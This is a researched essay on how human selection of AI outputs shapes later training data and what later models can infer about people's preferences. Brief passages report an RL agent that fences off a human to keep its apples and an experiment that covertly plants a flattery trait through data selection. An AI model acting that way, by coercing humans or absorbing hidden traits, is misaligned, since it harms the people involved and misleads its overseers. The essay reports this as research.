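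### Designed proteins and predicted crystals

Scientific databases also accept AI outputs, but acceptance depends less on reviewers' opinions than it does in Mathlib. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, accepts only structures determined by experiment, so an AI-designed protein can enter only after a laboratory has made it and measured its shape. Before the laboratory work, scientists choose a target, such as a virus protein that the design should attach to, and decide which candidates to test. The entry therefore reflects considerable human choice about the goal, but the experiment determines whether the structure is real. Designs that fail in the laboratory are usually not entered.

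Later models train on this archive. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, learned mainly from it. Developers generally select entries by release date, experimental quality and similarity to other entries, so designed proteins can end up in training sets. But they are a small part of the archive, and the main training data for AlphaFold 3 stops in September 2021, before most current AI design tools existed.

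In 2021, AlphaFold 2's developers ran a larger feedback loop without testing the model's outputs in a laboratory. They used a first version of the model to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept its high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on them. Three quarters of the training examples came from these predictions and one quarter from experiments. Accuracy improved, whereas code models that reviewed their own work got worse. Unlike those models, AlphaFold had a large and steady supply of measured structures. No person chose the individual predictions, so the extra data contained very little human preference.

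Crystals are usually selected by computed stability. A program calculates whether any combination of competing materials made of the same elements has lower energy than the proposed crystal. If one does, the crystal is theoretically unstable. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project used AI to propose 2.2 million crystals that passed a test of this kind, and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Scientists chose the method and thresholds, but nobody judged whether each crystal was worth having. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

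These outputs also feed later models. GNoME retrained its models after every round on the newly calculated energies, including those of candidates that turned out to be unstable, so its training data included the kind of failures that a code corpus limited to merged changes would leave out. Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals, was trained on about 600,000 structures from two databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria. Machine learning had guided part of the search used to build Alexandria.

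The results reported for AlphaFold, GNoME and MatterGen cover accuracy and stability, but not how much scientists' choices of target influence what a later model designs. Researchers could measure that influence by training the same protein-design model with and without the designed entries and comparing its proposals. For crystals, the effect of human choice is probably weaker, because the criteria for adding them to training sets reflect almost nothing about what anyone wants the material for.

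### When volume outweighs review

Suppose that a carefully reviewed source has $C$ tokens, an unreviewed one has $U$, and a builder repeats the reviewed source $w$ times. Its share of the training data is

$$\frac{wC}{wC + U}.$$

Mathlib would make up about 18% of a corpus, by lines of code, that also contained the four AI-generated Lean libraries. Builders would have to give it a weight of about 4.5 to bring it to half, or 9 if those libraries doubled in size. Reviewers can't work much faster to match such growth, so builders would have to keep raising the weight or leave out more unreviewed material. Raising the weight by repeating Mathlib also has limits, because a model that sees the same text many times tends to memorize it.

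Unreviewed code can grow quickly. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month. Widyasari's team describes a compiler that Anthropic published, to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. That is about a fifth the size of Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over years.

Dataset builders already change how much weight each source gets, but usually for other reasons. Clean-PR keeps at most 2,000 examples per repository, which prevents a few busy projects from dominating but doesn't limit the total from many small ones. For example, 100,000 repositories with 20 pull requests each would keep all two million. The older method that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison reduces large projects much more. Its formula keeps about 225 pull requests on average from a repository with 500 suitable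 ones, and 100 from a repository with 10,000. Large projects with strict review therefore lose influence to smaller ones where the author may be the only reviewer.

Someone building a training set could give extra weight to pull requests reviewed by somebody other than the author, to include more human judgement. Of 268 merged agent pull requests that Amplifying sampled from more established repositories in August 2026, 44% had such a reviewer. Requiring one would remove the other 56%, including any that only the person running the agent had checked, however carefully.

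## What a later model can infer from the surviving outputs alone

Code that a second person approved usually reaches a corpus without the review, so a later model has to work from the code alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem for robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argued that where people have been living or working, things are already arranged largely as they want them. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room can therefore learn something about what the person who lives there wants, even if it has never seen that person act.

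### An unbroken vase

In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way.

The method starts with many possible reward functions $r$ for Alice. For each one, it considers every sequence of moves she could have made in her last $T$ steps, and calculates how probable that past would be if she had acted on $r$. It assumes that she nearly always takes an action with a clear advantage, and chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good. Adding up the pasts that end in the observed state $s$ gives

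$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\text{pasts that end in } s} P(\text{past} \mid r).$$

The method then picks the reward function that makes the observed state most probable.

Suppose Alice had four equally quick ways across the room, and two of them would break the vase. If she didn't care about vases, it would survive one crossing half the time. If she cared a lot, it would nearly always survive. An unbroken vase after one crossing therefore favours her caring a lot over her not caring by about 2 to 1. If the vase is still unbroken after ten crossings, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1.

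In the experiment, the rooms were small grids. The researchers listed by hand the features Alice might care about and gave the robot her starting point. The method inferred a penalty for broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because most routes from her starting point crossed one. That mistake almost disappeared when the method treated every starting point as equally likely.

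Three other rooms show what the method can and can't recover.

| What the robot found | What the method inferred about Alice | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples in a basket that had been empty | She wants apples in baskets | Picked more apples, though nobody had given it a task |
| A working toy train, and one of two batteries gone | She wants the train to run and doesn't want batteries | Put the other battery in the train |
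| An unbroken vase far from her route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

In the battery room, a dislike of batteries explains the missing battery almost as well as a wish to keep the train running, so the method inferred some of each. In the last room, Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact was no evidence of her preference. When the method allowed for other starting points, Alice passed the vase in some possible pasts, and the robot avoided it.

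The conclusions also depend on how long the method assumes Alice had been there. If it assumed that she had been picking apples for 100 steps and had collected only two, it inferred that she didn't much want apples. Similarly, when a kind of lemma rarely appears in Mathlib, a later model has difficulty inferring whether maintainers dislike such lemmas or have hardly ever received one.

The robot also had to know exactly how its world worked to tell which features people had caused. Lindner, Shah and colleagues partly removed this requirement in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They trained models to work backwards from an observed state to the actions that might have led to it, and reproduced a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

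### A finished state as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this kind of evidence on the same footing as ratings and comparisons. They treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has written down. Shoes lined up neatly by a door are evidence about the household because somebody could have left them in a heap. The chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, as in the formula for Midjourney's four images. For a finished state, the options are all the states that the person could have brought about:

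$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta \bar r(s')}},$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward of the pasts that end in $s$, and $\beta$ is higher for people who choose more reliably.

If Alice cares about nothing, the first formula gives a higher probability to states that can come about in many ways, such as a heap of shoes. The second gives every state the same probability, so a heap counts as evidence that she likes heaps. The first works better for AI outputs, because some patterns are common in them for reasons unrelated to anyone's wishes.

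Both methods are designed to infer preferences, whereas developers train language models to predict text. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested whether a system trained for another purpose would learn about preferences anyway. In a simulated world, an agent earned reward by collecting apples. If it took too many, a human got angry and began taking them back. The agent could stop this with an electric fence, but the fence reduced its reward at every step while it was on, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the human became angry.

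Wichers trained a small classifier on 50 labelled examples to tell from an agent's internal activity whether a human was content. The agent had not been trained to judge the human's mood. The classifier scored 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5, while a classifier that saw only the picture of the world scored 0.80. When the agent lost nothing if the human took its apples, the classifier that read its internal activity scored 0.79, no better than the one that saw only the picture.

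The agent learned about the human when its reward depended on doing so. A language model in pretraining is trained only to predict text, so it would represent maintainers' preferences to the extent that this helps it predict their files. Unlike the agent, it also never observes anyone's reactions.

### From a room to a corpus

A library like Mathlib resembles Alice's room in that many possible proofs are missing, partly because people didn't want them there. But the two differ in several ways.

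Shah and colleagues considered one person, Alice, and left the case of people with different goals sharing a room for later work. A corpus combines thousands of projects, so a single reward function fitted to it may not match anyone's preferences. If 70% of adopted answers are direct and 30% contain caveats, the cause could be one group with a mild preference for directness or two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

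A later model also lacks a record of which candidates people saw. The robot had the rules of its world and could compute what else might have happened. To do the same for a corpus, a model would need a record of what every AI system proposed for every task, including drafts that nobody submitted.

A wrong guess about which alternatives a person saw can reverse the conclusion about what they prefer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

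The researchers also simulated people choosing paths through small grids with patches of lava. A wrong assumption about which paths people had considered typically did no harm. Some kinds of error helped as often as they hurt, so they balanced out on average. The worst errors came when only the robot had considered the best path and the person and the robot each had options the other lacked. In one test, the simulated people considered only paths that ended at the goal, which forced them through lava. The robot assumed that they had turned down a path that avoided the lava, and drew badly wrong conclusions about what they wanted.

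A later model could make the same mistake with adopted code. A programmer may merge a fix with long comments or extra helper functions because it was the only working one an agent produced. If the model treated that fix as preferred over every other possible fix, it would overestimate how much people like those features.

Shah and colleagues add that people want some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Similarly, AI-written code may have a good feature because models reliably produce it, without any reviewer selecting for it.

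### One pattern, several explanations

In the selection formula, $p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,H(x)$, the multiplier $H$ contains all of the effect of human choice. A later model trains on data distributed as $p_{\text{next}}$. Recovering $H$ would require dividing by $p$, the share of each output before selection, but the corpus doesn't contain $p$.

Suppose that 75% of the AI-written proofs in a library are tidy. At least three histories would produce this figure.

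| Tidy share of the proofs models proposed | What reviewers did | Tidy share of merged proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Merged tidy proofs three times as often | 75% |
| 75% | Merged both kinds equally often | 75% |
| 90% | Merged untidy proofs three times as often | 75% |

The first history supports the preference view, and the second supports the habits view. In the third, people prefer the opposite of what the library suggests. A million more merged proofs would not show which history occurred, because all three would produce the same proportions.

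Knowing the merge rate narrows the range. If reviewers merged 61% of all proposals, then the tidy proofs they merged were about 46% of everything proposed. The 39% they rejected could have been all tidy or all untidy, so the tidy share of proposals was between 46% and 85%. This rules out the third history, but not the second. The number of candidates also limits the range. Since $H$ never exceeds that number, a style that makes up 40% of the images people picked from sets of four must have been at least 10% of the images the model generated.

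Statisticians face the same obstacle whenever they have only a selected sample. *Sieve estimates for biased survival data* explains that an analyst with one biased sample can separate the selection from the original distribution only by assuming a mathematical form for one of them. Otherwise, the analyst needs a second biased sample that overlaps the first. For code, two projects would have to review the same proposals independently. The share of the first project's accepted tidy proofs that the second also accepted would then estimate how often the second accepts tidy proofs. But contributors rarely submit the same change to two projects.

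*Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* (2023) calls inference "hopeless" when nothing is known about how the selected population relates to the original one. Its method can use some outside facts, such as a census figure, to set upper and lower limits on the answer, just as the merge rate set limits for the tidy proofs.

### What could supply the missing baseline

**Earlier models.** If the model that wrote the outputs is still available, a researcher can give it the same tasks and see what it produces without selection. With many candidates per choice, the formula of Ferbach and colleagues then works in reverse:

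$$r(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{next}}(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the earlier two-style example, one round with unlimited candidates triples the odds of the better style, and taking the logarithm of 3 recovers the reward difference the example assumed.

This is harder with real code. Companies retire models, and few people publish the requests they gave an agent. Repeating one request also can't reproduce a session in which a programmer rejected two drafts and steered the third. Even a good estimate of $H$ might not describe what people wanted before they used AI. In Wei and colleagues' equations, seeing a model's outputs changes users' tastes, so $H$ depends partly on $p$.

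Knowing which outputs came from AI would let a researcher compare them with human work from the same project. But labels are optional, and software is poor at identifying AI work without them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' signatures, and trained detectors to find the agents' commits. The detectors often gave agents' commits higher scores than human ones, mostly because agents wrote longer messages and made larger changes. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. But only 5.9% of the commits came from agents, and at that share only a third of the commits the best detector flagged were an agent's.

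Identifying which agent produced a piece of work is much easier when the work is known to be an agent's. A classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) achieved a combined accuracy score of 97.2% in identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. Models' habits evidently survive in published work, as the habits view holds. But a label showing which agent wrote an accepted output gives no information about that agent's rejected outputs.

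Recent code classed as human may also be an unreliable baseline for comparison with AI code. Horikawa and colleagues found that the median message on commits classed as human grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26. People may have started writing longer messages, perhaps after reading those of agents, or some of the commits may be unlabelled AI work.

Rejected pull requests are the most direct source of evidence of reviewers' choices. Together with the accepted ones, they make up everything submitted, so a researcher can measure how often reviewers accept each kind of proposal. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, a 2021 study of the large open-source project OpenStack, made this comparison before coding agents existed. It found that accepted patches resembled the existing code more than abandoned ones did. If reviewers of AI code also favour code that resembles the rest of the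 project, their choices would be hard to notice from the accepted outputs alone.

Even this baseline is already partly selected, because people discard some drafts before submitting anything.

### How much evidence one accepted output gives

Suppose that somebody does know $p$, and that a fixed rule accepts a fraction $a$ of outputs and rejects the rest. Every accepted output is then $1/a$ times as common among the accepted ones as it was among the proposals. Seeing such an output multiplies the odds that this filter acted by $1/a$. In bits, where each bit doubles the odds, that is

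$$\log_2 \frac{1}{a}.$$

This is a ceiling. A looser rule, which accepts some kinds of output only somewhat more often than others, gives less on average.

For agents' pull requests in popular repositories, the table uses the earlier merge rate of 61% from Peralta and colleagues. A smaller sample in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) had a higher rate, with 475 of 567 pull requests merged (84%).

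| Selection | Share accepted | Most evidence per accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| One Midjourney image from four | 25% | 2 bits |
| Agents' pull requests in popular repositories | 61% | 0.7 bits |
| Versions of code in the MathlibPR dataset | 72% | 0.48 bits |
| The smaller sample of agents' pull requests | 84% | 0.26 bits |
| Codex's performance fixes in projects that merge most agent work | 96% | 0.06 bits |

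The Mathlib figure is lower than the 0.86 bits calculated earlier for a review outcome because that average included rejections, which are rarer than acceptances and therefore more informative.

Evidence from separate outputs adds up. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of independent choices, which is the same as adding their bits of evidence. Ten merges at 0.7 bits each give about 7 bits, or odds of 130 to 1 that the filter acted, and twenty give odds of about 18,000 to 1.

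Looser selection rules take more outputs to detect. In the first history in the table of tidy proofs, tidy proofs are 1.5 times as common among merged proofs as among the proposals, so each one gives 0.58 bits of evidence for a filter. Untidy proofs are half as common, so each one gives 1 bit against. With 75 tidy proofs in every 100, the average is 0.19 bits per proof, so 100 proofs would favour a filter by nearly 500,000 to 1. A weak preference is therefore easy to detect in a large library if the baseline is known. If the models might have written 75% tidy proofs from the start, the same 100 proofs are no evidence of a filter.

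The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. When one maintainer merges fifty changes from the same agent in an afternoon, those merges are closer to a single decision to trust that agent.

Rejections for reasons other than preference reduce the evidence further. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 38% of 600 rejected agent pull requests received no meaningful human review. If such rejections affect every style of code equally, they lower the merge rate without changing which styles survive. In the earlier estimates, disagreement over approach or design accounted for roughly 5% of rejected bug fixes and 15% of rejected performance fixes. Applying those shares to Peralta's 39% rejection rate implies that reviewers' taste removed only 3% to 9% of the code that would otherwise have been merged. The ceiling then falls from 0.7 bits per merge to between 0.04 and 0.13.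 A researcher would need at least 77 to 223 merges, instead of 15, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that reviewers' taste had influenced which code was merged.

The Grönwall lemma passed much stricter selection. It was one of 3 lemmas left from 9,148, which amounts to at most 11.6 bits of selection. GPT-5.1, Lean and the other automatic gates account for 2.6 bits, the researchers' choice of six lemmas for 8, and the maintainers' acceptance of three of those six for 1. The 8 bits overstate how much the researchers' judgement contributed, because the researchers held back most of their proofs to avoid burdening Mathlib's volunteers. A later model that finds the lemma in Mathlib doesn't see any of these counts.

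Detecting that people filtered the outputs is also easier than identifying the rule they used. Picking one rule from 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about 10 bits of information, and no amount of data can separate two rules that agree on every output the models produced.

Strong, consistent selection leaves a trace that software can detect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model selected, from 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the 25,000 that best fitted a hidden instruction, such as one to flatter the user. No answers were changed. Different student models trained on the selected pairs all picked up the trait. The researchers then searched for the instruction that best accounted for the data, and found the trait in the selected pairs but not in a random sample. The selection was strong, since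 keeping 3.4% of the pairs allows up to 4.9 bits of information per kept pair, and consistent, since one model applied the same instruction throughout. The pairs also included the worse answers, which a corpus of merged code leaves out.

### Copying choices and representing reasons

A model can match people's choices by reproducing the mix of outputs they accepted, or by representing what they were trying to achieve. The results may be identical on familiar tasks, but they differ when the best output is one that no earlier model wrote. The selection formula keeps the probability of such an output at zero, whereas a model that had learned the goal could still favour it.

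*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of whether a language model that learns from choices also gains access to the reasons behind them. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. Each character's weights for the five features were random and could be negative, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training data.

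The models learned to choose as the characters would. The weights implied by their new choices correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they weighed each feature. The answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. Without the fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.10 and about zero, so the answers weren't guesses based on what most people like. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

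So a model that has seen only choices can state some of what lay behind them, though less accurately than it can imitate the choices. But Plunkett and colleagues showed both options in each training example, and every example for a character followed the same fixed weights. A corpus of surviving outputs lacks the rejected options and a single author. Plunkett and colleagues also take no position on whether the models reached their answers by anything like introspection.

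Other work suggests that this ability may be narrow. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector could reproduce the behaviour a model had learned to describe, and that these vectors were specific to one domain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is mostly generic. In its tests, training models to predict their own tendency to agree with people made their predictions much more accurate, but it also changed that tendency, so scoring the predictions against the original behaviour overstated the models' self-knowledge.

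*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one model can recover another's rule from examples. The first model labelled texts by some concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw only the texts and their labels, and wrote down the rule it inferred. The researchers then applied that rule to new texts and measured how closely the resulting labels matched the original ones.

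Of about 1,200 concepts, models could usually pass on those that depend on a short, self-contained part of the text. Concepts that concern a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent, may become transferable as models improve. Concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain hard to transfer even with examples. People agreed with each other moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to pass on, so most of these concepts are meaningful to people.

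This suggests that a later model would infer a preference for short proofs more easily than a sense of whether a theory is coherent, which is close to what Mathlib's reviewers find hardest to explain. The second model also had the advantage of seeing examples of both labels, whereas a corpus of accepted outputs contains only one.

A model's internal activity can contain information about human preferences that the model can't state. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed two replies. The classifiers picked the reply people preferred in 61% to 65% of new pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), similar classifiers worked almost as well on models fresh from pretraining as on models trained on preferences, with accuracy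 usually within 3 percentage points. On one dataset they were about 60% accurate, close to the 63% rate of agreement between human raters.

Pretraining therefore teaches models something about what people like. But models could have learned this from the many reviews, arguments and advice that people wrote, and these experiments can't show whether adopted outputs contributed. The classifiers also learned from pairs of replies in which the better one was labelled, so the results don't show that a model would use this information without being trained to.

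Examples seem to affect behaviour more than statements of principle. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter for how they should behave. When the researchers replaced demonstrations of two clauses with the same amount of text describing models that followed them, the training had less effect on the behaviour those clauses covered. Adopted outputs are demonstrations with no charter attached, so they are well suited to imitation.

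A closer test would be to train one model on accepted outputs alone and a second on a random sample of the same proposals. Both models would then choose between new solutions for which reviewers had already recorded their preferences, written in a style that neither model had seen. If the first model did better only on familiar styles, it would have learned to copy what reviewers accepted. If it also did better on the unfamiliar style, it would have learned something about their reasons.
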